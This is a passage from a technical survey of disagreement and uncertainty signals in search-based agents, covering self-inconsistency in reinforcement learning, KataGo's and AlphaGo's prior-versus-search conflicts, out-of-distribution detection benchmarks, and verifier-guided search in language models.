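Filos and colleagues first tested self-inconsistency on a grid of 25 cells. They collected 500 steps of random movement starting from the bottom right corner and removed every step into or out of the top left cell. After they trained on the remaining steps, self-inconsistency was higher in the withheld cell than in the visited ones. With estimates up to 20 steps ahead, the pattern looked similar to that of an ordinary ensemble of value functions. They ran this test once and present it as a qualitative result.

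The grid is a favourable case for the signal. It contains no rewards, so the true value of every cell is zero. The model and the value function were tables of random numbers at the start, and training corrected only the entries for which it had data. The withheld cell kept its random entries, and there was no reason for those to agree. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so its errors in an unfamiliar state may be similar at every depth.

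The larger test used five games from Procgen, a collection of video games that can generate any number of levels. Filos and colleagues trained an agent called Muesli on different numbers of levels, for 100 million frames per run, and then measured self-inconsistency on both the training levels and new ones. Self-inconsistency was low on the training levels however many there were. It was higher on the new levels, but as the number of training levels grew, it fell and the agent's scores on the new levels improved. An ordinary ensemble of five value outputs behaved similarly, although Filos and colleagues ran that comparison only once.

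Two details of the set-up limit how far this result applies to other agents. The Procgen signal used depths 1 to 5 and left out the direct estimate, so it did not compare the agent's immediate judgement with its look-ahead. Filos and colleagues also added fixed random networks to the model's value and reward outputs so that its predictions would vary more in unvisited states. The model can learn to cancel these random contributions where it has training data, but they remain elsewhere. The signal might be weaker in an agent without these networks, such as KataGo.

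Like Grupen and colleagues' divergences, these results are averages, so they don't show how well an alarm would work on single states. Suppose the signal is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 on familiar levels and 0.2 on new ones, and a standard deviation of 0.1 on both. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar states would then catch only about 26% of new ones. Filos and colleagues did not test a threshold or report detection and false-alarm rates.

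Nor did the Procgen test involve an opponent, who could look for exploit-prone states where the estimates agree.

### Using the signal to explore

Filos and colleagues also tested the signal by letting it influence the agent's actions. In the grid, a policy that always moved towards high self-inconsistency was more likely to reach the withheld cell than a random policy. A policy that avoided inconsistency was less likely to reach it, even after they raised from 10% to 50% the chance that the environment would replace the agent's move with a random one.

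They then used the signal to help a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk. The robot normally receives between 0 and 1 points per step, depending on its posture and speed. To make the task harder, they set every reward below a cut-off to zero, so the robot received nothing until it could already move fairly well. The standard Dreamer agent followed its learned policy. The other versions planned ahead with the model, and two of them added a bonus for uncertain states. The highest possible score is 1,000:

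| | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Dreamer | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Planning with the average estimate | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Average plus ordinary ensemble's disagreement | 1,000 | 980 | 280 |
| Average plus self-inconsistency | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |

At a cut-off of 0.3, seeking inconsistency raised the score from 570 to 1,000. Planning with the average alone accounts for 120 of those 430 points, so most of the gain seems to come from the bonus. At 0.5 the improvement over the average is less certain, because each score comes from only three runs and has a standard error of 60 or 70 points.

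These results suggest that an agent can often learn from states where its value estimates disagree, but false positives do less harm when disagreement guides exploration than when it triggers an alarm. If the exploration bonus leads the agent to a harmless state that it already understands, it loses a little time. An agent that stopped or called for help in every such state might be useless.

In another of their experiments, on five miniature Atari games, an agent that used only the five-step estimate scored lower in every game than one that used only the one-step estimate. In Breakout, the five-step agent scored 4.2 and the one-step agent scored 13.8, while an agent that averaged the estimates scored 22.0. Looking further ahead with a learned model adds the model's errors at each step, so the deepest estimate isn't necessarily the best.

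### Uncertainty in a search tree

Filos and colleagues leave to future work the use of self-inconsistency in Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero uses. They remark that this search already computes something similar, since its running averages combine values from many depths. A program could measure self-inconsistency by averaging the network's values separately at each depth of the tree and calculating how much those averages differ. No one seems to have published a test of this idea.

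*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) is probably the closest follow-up. It extends AlphaZero and MuZero, a later program that learns its own model. Whenever the search adds a state to the tree, it stores an estimate of how uncertain the network's value is there. This estimate depends on a learned prediction of value uncertainty and on either how often the agent has visited similar states or how new the state appears. The search then passes the uncertainty back up the tree and averages it much as it does the values.

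In a game with known rules and no discount, the uncertainty at the top of the tree is the average uncertainty of the positions the search evaluated. It therefore measures something different from self-inconsistency. If a search evaluates ten familiar positions, half with a 10% chance of winning and half with a 90% chance, the values differ widely but the average uncertainty is low. If the ten positions are strange and the network gives each a 99% chance, the uncertainty could be high even though the values agree.

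The second case resembles a shared blind spot, so this method might detect some errors that produce no conflict. It would work only if the measure of newness responded to whatever had misled the network. A cyclic attack, for example, builds a rare ring out of ordinary local shapes, and a detector that relied mainly on local shapes could classify the position as familiar.

Oren and colleagues tested their method as a way to explore. In one task, the agent wrote short programs in a language with a single instruction and received a reward only for a correct program. AlphaZero with the new search solved the harder of two such problems in far fewer attempts than standard AlphaZero. In another task, where a reward lay in the far corner of a grid, the agent also learned faster than an otherwise equivalent agent that did not pass uncertainty through its search. Oren and colleagues suggest that subtracting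 the uncertainty from value estimates could make them more cautious, but they did not test whether the method could warn of unfamiliar or exploitable states.

### When looking ahead makes an agent worse

The studies of altered Go boards treated the result of a deeper search as correct. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can be a mistake even when the agent looks ahead with an exact model. The researchers started with Rainbow agents that already played Atari games at a superhuman level. These agents estimate the value of each available action and choose the highest. The researchers added a search that tried every sequence of up to four actions in the game emulator, added up the rewards, and applied the agent's value function to the final states.

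In many games the search lowered the agent's score, sometimes to the level of random play, and looking just one step ahead lowered it the most. The emulator gives the search the correct rewards and future states, so the worse decisions must come from the value estimates.

They illustrate the problem with a position from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The ball is falling and the agent should move left. Its direct estimates are highest for this action, but with one step of look-ahead, the state that follows it has the lowest value, so the agent moves right when it uses the search. That low value is accurate, because the agent is about to lose the game, but the value function overestimates the states that follow the other actions. The trained agent nearly always moves left here, so it rarely saw those states during training.

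Hallak and colleagues found that the original agent and its one-step look-ahead chose the same action in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. A warning triggered by every disagreement would have flagged 82% of states in Breakout and 98% in Frostbite, although the agent plays both games very well without search.

Agreement was lower than chance. A random action would match the agent's choice 25% of the time in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6% of the time in Frostbite, which has 18. The look-ahead must have been biased against the agent's own choices.

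Taking the highest of several noisy estimates can produce this bias. Suppose all the actions in a state are equally good, the estimate for the agent's own action is exact, and the estimates for the others have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-rated of three alternatives will look about 0.85 points better than it is, and the highest-rated of 17 about 1.8 points better. The search would choose the agent's own action one time in eight with three alternatives, and almost never with 17.

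As a remedy, they subtract a penalty from every action except the one the agent would have chosen without search. They set the size of this penalty by measuring the Bellman error, which is the difference between an action's direct value and its value after one step of look-ahead. The Bellman error contains the same information as self-inconsistency calculated from depths 0 and 1. It was about 1.5 times as large for the other actions as for the agent's own choice in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite.

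For a search of depth d with A available actions, the penalty is approximately

γᵈ · [√(ln A) · (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d−1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8],

where δₒ is the Bellman error of the agent's own action and δₑ is the average for the others. In a two-step search with four actions, if δₒ is 1 point and δₑ is 1.5, the penalty is about 1.1 points before the discount. The search can overrule the agent only if another action looks better by more than that.

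With the correction, looking one step ahead improved on the original agent, and each additional step raised the score further. A four-step search more than doubled the score in several games and raised it about fivefold in BeamRider. Asteroids was the only game where the uncorrected search did as well as the corrected one. Hallak and colleagues also tried different multipliers for the penalty, so some of the improvement may depend on that tuning.

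A conflict between the direct estimate and the look-ahead therefore doesn't show which one is wrong. In the pass attack on KataGo, the search correctly contradicted the network because it reached the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. In the Breakout position, the search was wrong because it stopped after one step and relied on the value function in a state that had rarely come up in training. An alarm could record how much of a conflicting look-ahead estimate comes from real rewards or finished games, and treat the conflict differently when nearly all of that estimate comes from the network.

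There is more reason to trust the search in programs like AlphaZero, because they use it during training. Their networks learn from positions reached by following the search's choices, so its preferred moves shouldn't routinely lead to unfamiliar positions. Hallak and colleagues make the same point about Atari agents and trained some with search from the start. In Breakout, an agent trained with a four-step search scored 620, compared with 377 for the same learning method without search. But this protection covers only positions that occur in training, and an adversary may lead the game to others.

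When the agent has to learn its model of the game, the search can also mispredict what its actions will do. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023) reports that an imperfect model severely reduced the performance of ordinary tree search in miniature Atari games. Steering the search away from parts of the model that seemed unreliable recovered some or all of the loss. The size of the recovery depended strongly on the precision of the uncertainty estimate, so a rough disagreement signal might not be enough.

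### Recent benchmarks for unfamiliar states

Researchers have recently begun to test detectors of unfamiliar states more systematically, but the main benchmarks don't include self-inconsistency or any other signal from the agent's value function. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, with nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, delayed observations and a stuck engine control. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) then extended the test to fifteen detectors and six environments, including simulated walking robots and a miniature version of Breakout. Its main comparison used the four faults that the researchers could adjust reliably in every environment.

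Both studies report a score called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These four detectors appear in one or both studies:

| Detector | What it measures | LunarLander, nine faults | Six environments, four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | How unusual a step looks to two models, one predicting forwards and one backwards | Not tested | 0.958 |
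| PEDM | Smallest error among the sampled predictions of several models | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Forward prediction error | Error of a single model's prediction | Not tested | 0.911 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between several models' predictions | 0.720 | 0.864 |

The best detector, ACTI, flagged 12.8% of normal steps when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. Its backward model added no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using the forward model alone. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped more, raising the AUROC by 0.040 at a medium fault strength compared with scoring each step separately. Averaging suits a fault that lasts for hundreds of steps, but it could hide a conflict that appears only at the one move where a Go program can still avoid losing.

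Ensemble disagreement is the closest of these detectors to self-inconsistency, because it compares predictions only with each other. In both studies it did worse than PEDM, which compares predictions with the state that actually followed. Only a detector like PEDM can detect a false prediction that several models agree on, but it can't do so until the agent has acted. Filos and colleagues point out that self-inconsistency is available beforehand, so an agent could use it to avoid the action.

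The benchmarks also show that a test of self-inconsistency would need to control for time, because anomaly scores often rise or fall during an ordinary run. If the fault always starts a third of the way through, a detector whose score rises with time will appear to detect it. To prevent this, the researchers paired each faulty run with a normal one that had the same random seed, and compared scores at the same time step. On LunarLander, this reduced the AUROC of one detector from 0.90 to 0.54. In the larger study, when earlier steps were compared with later ones, eight of the fifteen detectors reported a fault in runs that had none.

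Value estimates are likely to have the same problem. In Go, the network's estimates often become more certain as the game nears its end, so the differences between depths may shrink even when nothing unusual has happened. A fair test would compare attacked and ordinary positions at the same stage of the game and with similar estimated chances of winning. This effect could also influence the Procgen comparison, because an agent that fails early on new levels sees a different mix of situations from one that completes them.

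Detection also depends on the strength of the disturbance. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tests a detector for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The detector is a network trained to reconstruct familiar examples, and it flags examples whose reconstruction error is above a threshold that only 1% of familiar examples exceed. Detection was nearly perfect when the researchers changed the recorded actions a lot, but considerably worse for small changes, which an attacker would presumably prefer.

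High scores on these benchmarks would not carry over directly to game-playing programs under attack. In three of the four faults behind the main results, the researchers altered the recorded observations after the run had ended, so the agent never had to act on them. The detectors that did best also work by finding steps that break the expected dynamics, and an attack on KataGo contains none because every move follows the rules of Go. KataGo does predict the opponent's behaviour badly, so the nearest equivalent would be to measure how low a prior it gave to each move the opponent played. This would need no extra search, but it would also flag games against weak players, whose moves are often just as unexpected.

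## Conflicts in ordinary strong play: AlphaGo and KataGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. The two most celebrated moves of the match were AlphaGo's move 37 in game two, which AlphaGo won, and Lee's move 78 in game four, which AlphaGo lost. According to Google, each move had a one in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. In a strong program, prior and search often disagree when nothing is wrong, so the size of a conflict is weak evidence of trouble on its own.

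### Move 37

Google DeepMind explains that AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a game, it estimated how likely a human was to play each move and used these probabilities to guide its search. The one in 10,000 figure for move 37 was therefore the policy prior, and AlphaGo's search selected the move despite this low probability.

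Fan Hui, a professional who had lost an earlier match to AlphaGo, says on Google Arts & Culture that he admires the move, though it contradicts all conventional teaching and no experienced human would have played it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Since KataGo learned without human games, this match is a reasonably independent sign that the search was right.

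An alarm that compared prior and search would almost certainly have gone off at move 37. If the search gave the move half its visits, the KL divergence was at least 3.9 nats, however the other visits were distributed. At 90%, it was at least 8.0 nats. The divergence was only 2.1 nats in the invented position A, where search rejected the prior's favourite move and no longer showed a comfortable lead.

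This conflict arose because the prior predicted what people play while the search looked for a win. KataGo's prior predicts KataGo's own search, so a move can surprise people without the prior and the search disagreeing. In *Interesting top policy move*, Wu, posting as lightvector, shows a KataGo move that he found striking partly because the network preferred it by a wide margin before any search.

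### Move 78

Lee's move was a wedge, a stone placed between two of AlphaGo's. WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. The estimate "dived" only at move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

An alarm for swings in value would therefore have sounded eight moves after the mistake, when AlphaGo had already made four moves in reply to the wedge. It is unknown whether an alarm that compared the prior with the search would have sounded at move 79, because Hassabis gave the value network's output but not the search's average value, the prior for move 79 or the visit counts.

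AlphaGo had probably searched the wedge very little before Lee played it. Uberdude infers this from the move's tiny probability in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, and the selection formula supports the inference. If all of Lee's replies had looked equally good, only about ten in every 100,000 visits would have gone to the wedge. Once Lee played it, AlphaGo had to start reading the position almost from scratch.

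AlphaGo could have used the low prior as a warning by flagging any opponent's move with a prior of one in 10,000 or less. It would then have flagged Lee's move before choosing move 79. Such flags need not be frequent. Lee had fewer than 300 legal moves at that point, so all the moves below the threshold had a combined probability of less than 3%. If the probabilities were accurate for Lee, he would have triggered at most two or three flags in a game of 180 moves, and probably fewer, because most of those moves were pointless and had much smaller priors.

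| Signal | Move 37, game two | Move 78, game four |
|---|---|---|
| Search departs from prior | Almost certainly sounds, though the move is good | Unknown |
| Swing in the value estimate | Unknown | Sounds at move 87, eight moves after the mistake |
| Opponent's move has a very low prior | Does not apply, since AlphaGo played it | Sounds before the mistake |

The last row is based on one famous game that AlphaGo lost. A beginner's blunder would also trigger the signal, and the signal would work less well for KataGo because its prior isn't a prediction of human play.

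It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was right. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, describes an early AlphaGo move in game five that looked like a mistake but might have been a creative and effective new idea. AlphaGo won that game after 280 moves, with commentators going back and forth about who was ahead. Someone compiling a test set from the match would have to decide whether a flag on that move was a success or a false alarm.

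### Why search departs from a sound prior

Training moves KataGo's prior towards the search's visit shares, so a conflict between the two usually marks things the network has yet to learn, some of which it may never learn. Grupen argues that AlphaZero's policy only has to be good enough for the search to turn it into strong play, which leaves little pressure to make the policy optimal by itself.

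A network and its search can disagree even when both are working correctly and the network has learned everything it could. Suppose a sacrifice works in one of ten positions that the network can't distinguish. The most accurate prior for the sacrifice is then 10%. In the nine positions where it fails, the search puts all its visits on other moves and the divergence is about 0.1 nats. In the tenth, the search puts all its visits on the sacrifice and the divergence is 2.3 nats.

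A commenter on *is alphago actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* argues that the moves most worth searching aren't always the ones most likely to be best. A kind of move that usually fails but is occasionally excellent is worth searching every time, even though the search will usually reject it.

The way search counts visits can also produce a divergence without any new evidence. Wu explains in KataGo's methods document that visit shares are generally sharper than the prior, even if every move has the same value, because of the +1 in the selection formula and because visits come in whole numbers. Suppose a favourite has a prior of 50% and fifty alternatives have 1% each, all equally good. Until the favourite has received 49 visits, its bonus is larger than that of any untried move, so the first 49 visits all go to it. Its visit share is then 100% and the divergence is 0.69 nats.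 After 100 visits, the favourite has 50 and each alternative has one, which matches the prior exactly, so the divergence is zero. A threshold of 0.5 nats would therefore trigger an alarm at 49 visits but not at 100.

During training, KataGo counters this sharpening by flattening the prior at the root of the search tree. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, with T starting at 1.25 and falling towards 1.1 during the game. An alarm would have to compare the search with the prior the search actually used, or it would count the flattening as disagreement.

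Since 2021, KataGo has also varied its exploration constant by position, searching more widely where the values in the tree vary a lot and focusing on fewer moves where they are stable. The same divergence can therefore mean different things in a fight and in a quiet opening.

Value estimates also change during an ordinary search. *Impartial Games* (2022) follows AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero through a standard chess position. Their priors differed slightly, but both programs soon settled on the same move. AlphaZero's estimate of White's chances still ranged from 65.7% to 74.1% depending on how many simulations it had run. A warning triggered by five-point changes would have gone off even though the chosen move stayed the same. In another position, Leela's prior initially led the search to explore a less useful move.

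### How often they disagree

Nobody seems to have published how often the raw network and the search choose different moves in normal games, let alone how that rate varies with the type of position or amount of search. Without this rate, nobody can say how unusual a given conflict is.

The prior gives a rough estimate of how often the search will reject the network's favourite move. If the prior is well calibrated, the search chooses moves with a prior of 20% about 20% of the time. When the favourite has an average prior of 70%, the search should therefore prefer another move in about 30% of positions. On this assumption, position A's change of favourite is not unusual, because a favourite with a prior of 80% should lose its place about one time in five.

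A few studies are closely related to this question. Husna and Müller played KataGo against an exact solver on solved endgames, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. This success rate measures how well the whole agent plays, and the failures could include positions where the prior and search agreed on a bad move.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* compares networks that imitate human players with the same networks plus search. Search made them much stronger in both chess and Go, and it helped most with the smallest exploration constants, which let the search differ most from the policy prior.

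The same work measures how often each version predicts the moves of human chess players. Search improved the predictions, and tended to improve them more in games with longer time limits. But the difference in accuracy is only a minimum for how often the raw network and the search disagree. If the network predicted 50% of moves correctly and the search 52%, the two would have to differ in at least 2% of positions, and could differ in many more.

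The missing numbers could come from KataGo's self-play files, which record statistics on policy surprise and search surprise, according to the official release notes (*New Neural Net Architecture!*). Anyone with those files could work out how the divergence is distributed over millions of positions. They would have to allow for the random noise that KataGo adds to the prior in self-play, and a program playing itself may also produce different conflicts from one playing people.

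### Surprise as a reason to study a position

KataGo treats conflict mainly as a sign that a position is worth learning from. Its policy surprise weighting takes all the positions in a self-play game that received a full search, and gives position i the weight

wᵢ = 1/2 + (n/2) · Dᵢ / (D₁ + … + Dₙ),

where n is the number of such positions and Dᵢ is the KL divergence of the training target, which comes from the search's visits, from the prior. The weights add up to n. Half of that total is shared equally, and the other half goes to positions in proportion to their divergence.

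Suppose a game has 100 fully searched positions, and the divergence is 0.1 nats in 99 of them and 3.9 nats in the other. Move 37 would have produced a divergence of at least 3.9 nats if it had received half the visits. The position with the high divergence gets a weight of 14.6, and the others get 0.86 each. KataGo then writes that position into the training data 14 times, and a fifteenth time with a probability of about 60%. Each of the others has an 86% chance of appearing once.

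Wu calls the method one of the larger improvements in the training run of early 2020, but gives no Elo figure. The bias it introduces doesn't worry him much, because the policy only has to suggest moves for the search to examine. Giving rare good moves somewhat too much weight therefore does little harm.

These weights are relative. Doubling the divergence of every position in a game would not change them, so the formula provides no threshold for an alarm. KataGo does use a threshold elsewhere. It normally leaves positions that received only a fast search out of the training data, but includes them if the divergence exceeds a cutoff. This is perhaps the closest thing to a disagreement alarm in a working Go program, although it only saves positions for training. Wu describes the cutoff as somewhat arbitrary and not carefully tuned.

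KataGo also gives a little extra weight to positions where the value was surprising, but Wu considers this "much more experimental and unproven". KataGo therefore provides little evidence on whether the value gap would make a better alarm than the policy divergence.

Surprise weighting speeds up learning only where the search has found a move that the policy underrated. Wu gives three examples of blind spots in an older KataGo network, where the correct moves had priors of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. The last is lower than the prior for move 37. Even so, each of these moves ranked above almost every other legal move. KataGo therefore directs half of its random noise in training towards moves that stand out in this way, so that the search is more likely to try them. Wu has not tested in a controlled run whether this helps.

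Training can also remove a conflict without removing the error. Wu describes how the search may keep undervaluing a tactic, which fills the training data with examples that reject it and pushes the prior for the move to nearly zero. Prior and search then agree, but both are wrong. Flattening the prior is partly meant to slow this process. If disagreement is used as an alarm, a decline late in training can therefore mean either that the network has learned more or that prior and search share a blind spot that has become harder to correct.

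### Correcting repeated value errors

KataGo uses conflicts over value during play as well. The same tactic often appears in many branches of a search tree, and the network may misjudge it each time until the search reads a few moves further. Subtree value bias correction uses the error found in one branch to adjust the network's evaluations in the others.

For each position n in the tree that the search has continued beyond, KataGo calculates an error

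e(n) = v(n) − s(n),

where v(n) is the network's value estimate and s(n) is the average value of the positions the search reached from there. It then groups positions by their recent local history. Two positions belong to the same group if the same player moved last, the last two moves were at the same points, the 5×5 area around the last move looks the same, and any ban on recapturing in a ko applies at the same point. The average error of a group is

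b = Σ e(n) · m(n)^0.8 / Σ m(n)^0.8,

where m(n) is the number of visits beyond n, so errors that rest on more search count for more. Finally, KataGo replaces the network's estimate for every position in the group with

v(n) − 0.35 · b.

Suppose the network gave each of two positions in a group a value of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1. The search values the first at 0.1 after 100 further visits and the second at 0.4 after ten. The network's errors are therefore 0.5 and 0.2, and their weighted average is about 0.46. When the same tactic appears in a third branch and the network again returns 0.6, KataGo uses 0.44 instead.

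Wu has published three estimates of the gain. Writing as lightvector (2020), he put it at "maybe" 20 to 60 Elo points in *KataGo v1.7 and other news*. The release notes give 20 to 50 for searches with several thousand visits, and the methods document gives 30 to 60. The gain is small, since 20 to 60 Elo points means winning about 53% to 59% of games against an otherwise equal program, but it is evidence that gaps between the network and the search contain information about recurring errors.

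The best setting Wu found subtracts only about a third of the average error. Part of each gap is presumably specific to one position and of little use for predicting the next. The error e(n) would still be a better disagreement signal than the gap described at the start, because its search average excludes the network's own estimate. An alarm could also look for groups in which many errors have the same sign, since scattered noise would rarely produce them.

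The correction is useful only if the positions it groups together are similar. NewReleases' *lightvector/KataGo v1.16.4* lists a change that stops applying the correction after a pass. A pass has no surrounding pattern of stones, so KataGo had been grouping unrelated positions. The method also cannot correct an error that the search never uncovers, such as misjudging a ring of stones when the search does not look far enough ahead to find its capture.

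### Predicting the size of a conflict

Since 2021 KataGo has also used an estimate of how wrong its value is likely to be. The network learns to predict the squared difference between its short-term value estimate and a weighted average of the values that later searches in the same game return. The average covers roughly the next six turns and gives the nearest ones the most weight.

Wu inspected positions by hand and reports that the predicted error is low in calm positions, rises sharply when a fight breaks out, and falls once the fight is settled. This is the best available description of where ordinary conflicts occur, though he gives no counts. A fixed threshold on the value gap would tend to trigger warnings during normal fights.

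The predicted error suggests a way round this. An alarm could divide the value gap by the square root of the predicted squared error:

z = (value after search − value estimate) / √(predicted squared error).

If the search lowers a value by 0.4 during a fight where the predicted squared error is 0.16, z is −1, which is unremarkable. The same drop in a calm position with a predicted squared error of 0.01 gives a z of −4. KataGo's analysis engine already reports the network's uncertainty, so calculating this ratio would require negligible extra computation. Nobody seems to have tested it as an alarm.

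KataGo does use a similar ratio in training. It has a second policy output, the optimistic policy, which learns mainly from positions where the player to move soon did much better than the network had predicted. Using this policy to guide the search for both players adds about 40 to 90 Elo points. Wu suspects that it directs the search toward lines that might contain a surprising tactic. AlphaGo's prior had almost ruled out a reply of this kind before move 78.

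During search, KataGo counts confident evaluations as more than one visit and uncertain ones as less than one. Together with the varying exploration constant, this made the program about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release, or about 50 if the older version also had a well-tuned constant. But the network learned its confidence from self-play, so it may be just as confident about a ring that is about to be captured. In that case the wrong evaluations would count for more, and the predicted error would not show that anything was unusual.

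## Language models that search with a verifier

A language model that solves a problem in steps can search much as a Go program does. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model called the generator proposes several possible next steps. A second model, the verifier, scores each partial solution between 0 and 1, and a search algorithm decides which ones to continue.

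The generator's probabilities for its next steps act as the policy prior, and the verifier's score as the value estimate. The nearest equivalent of a search result comes from completing a partial solution and seeing what answers it leads to. Some verifiers, called outcome value models, predict the chance of reaching a correct answer, much as KataGo predicts who will win. Others, called process reward models, score each step, and some of these judge only whether it is correct.

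### Where the match with Go fails

A finished Go game has a certain result, but a language model that finishes a maths problem usually has no answer key. It can use the verifier to score the solution, or make many attempts and take the most common answer. But the attempts all come from the generator, so counting their answers is mainly a more thorough way to measure its prior.

Following the rules of a task may also be weak evidence that a solution is right. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that plan disaster-response work by connecting 26 software tools. A plan could send the wrong image to a landslide-mapping tool and still pass every automatic check on the format of inputs and outputs.

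A method called tree search also does not necessarily look ahead. One tree search configuration in their study generated complete plans independently of each other. It found a correct plan for 153 of 183 tasks, and plain repeated sampling with the same prompt found one for 154.

The value of a partial solution depends on which model finishes it. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared verifier scores with the share of completed attempts that reached the correct answer. The difference between the two is the same value gap as in Go, measured here using known answers. The verifiers often overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker generators and for competition problems harder than those in the verifiers' training data. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates two causes of such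 gaps. The verifier may generalise badly, or it may have been trained on attempts by a different generator with a different chance of success.

A large gap between the verifier's score and the generator's success rate is therefore ambiguous. If a step is correct but a weak generator completes the solution correctly only 10% of the time, a verifier score of 0.95 is accurate as a rating of the step but overestimates the generator's chance of success by 85 percentage points.

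### Two worked problems

Suppose a price rises by 20% to $60, and the question is what it was before. The correct step is to divide 60 by 1.2, which gives $50. A fluent wrong step is to take 20% off $60, which gives $48. In a second problem, a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, and the question is its average speed. The tempting answer is 45 km/h, but the car spends twice as long on the slow leg, so the correct answer is 40. The figures in this table are invented:

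| | Price before the rise | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's probability for the wrong step | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Verifier's score for the wrong step | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Verifier's score for the correct step | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Eight attempts continued from the wrong step | All reach $48 | All reach 45 km/h |
| Check on the finished attempts | Adding 20% to $48 gives $57.60, so all eight fail | The verifier accepts all eight |

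In the price problem, the verifier scores the wrong step higher, but the completed attempts contradict that score before the agent commits to an answer. The conflict comes from the arithmetic check, without which eight attempts that all reached $48 would have seemed to confirm the score.

In the speed problem, the generator, the verifier and the completed attempts all reflect the same misconception, so there is no disagreement to detect. This corresponds to the shared blind spot in the cyclic attack.

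### When more search makes the result worse

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how verifier errors affect search. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on school-level word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. At each step, the search generated eight times as many partial solutions as it could keep, and the verifier selected which to keep. They compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions without a verifier. For both methods, they measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

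They also trained models without one difficulty level of MATH and tested them on that level. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage the search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling, using DeepSeekMath:

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, in training | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
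| Level 4, left out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, in training | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search did better than repeated sampling when it produced one solution and much worse when it produced 32. Coverage somewhat favours repeated sampling, because an agent with 32 solutions still has to pick one. Leaving a difficulty level out of training made the loss at 32 solutions 6.5 to 8.9 points larger with the value model, but only 1.3 to 2.3 points larger with the process reward model. Unfamiliarity therefore explains only a small part of the loss, though problems one difficulty level away are still fairly familiar.

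To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any attempt reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures they examined, the value model had discarded every valid candidate at some step. This test is lenient, because with 16 attempts, a flawed partial solution that succeeds 5% of the time still has a 56% chance of counting as valid.

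Researchers could therefore see the verifier's errors before the final answer was wrong, but only because they had the answer key, and an agent would have to detect the errors without it. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues completed each candidate once and had the same verifier score the finished solution. Ranking candidates by this score instead of the original one kept a valid candidate more often, by 1.8 percentage points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH, and 6.0 and 2.5 on the left-out Levels 4 and 5.

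The two scores must therefore have differed in some of the cases that affected the result. But choosing candidates almost at random helped more on MATH, by 6.1 points, and by 11.2 on each left-out level, so some of the benefit of completing the solutions may have come from shuffling a bad ranking. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often the two scores conflicted when the original choice was right, and they leave detecting verifier failures to future work.

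### Uncertainty inside the verifier

Yu, Li and Wang's follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), gives the verifier ten slightly different final layers. Each contains fixed random weights, which play the same role as the random networks Filos and colleagues added to their agent's model. If the ten scores differ widely, the verifier was probably trained on few similar solutions. This disagreement resembles self-inconsistency in video-game agents, but it is between parts of one verifier and doesn't involve the generator.

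The search drew a random score from each candidate's distribution and kept the highest, so uncertain candidates had a better chance of surviving. With Mistral on GSM8K, coverage was:

| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Search with ordinary value model | Search with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

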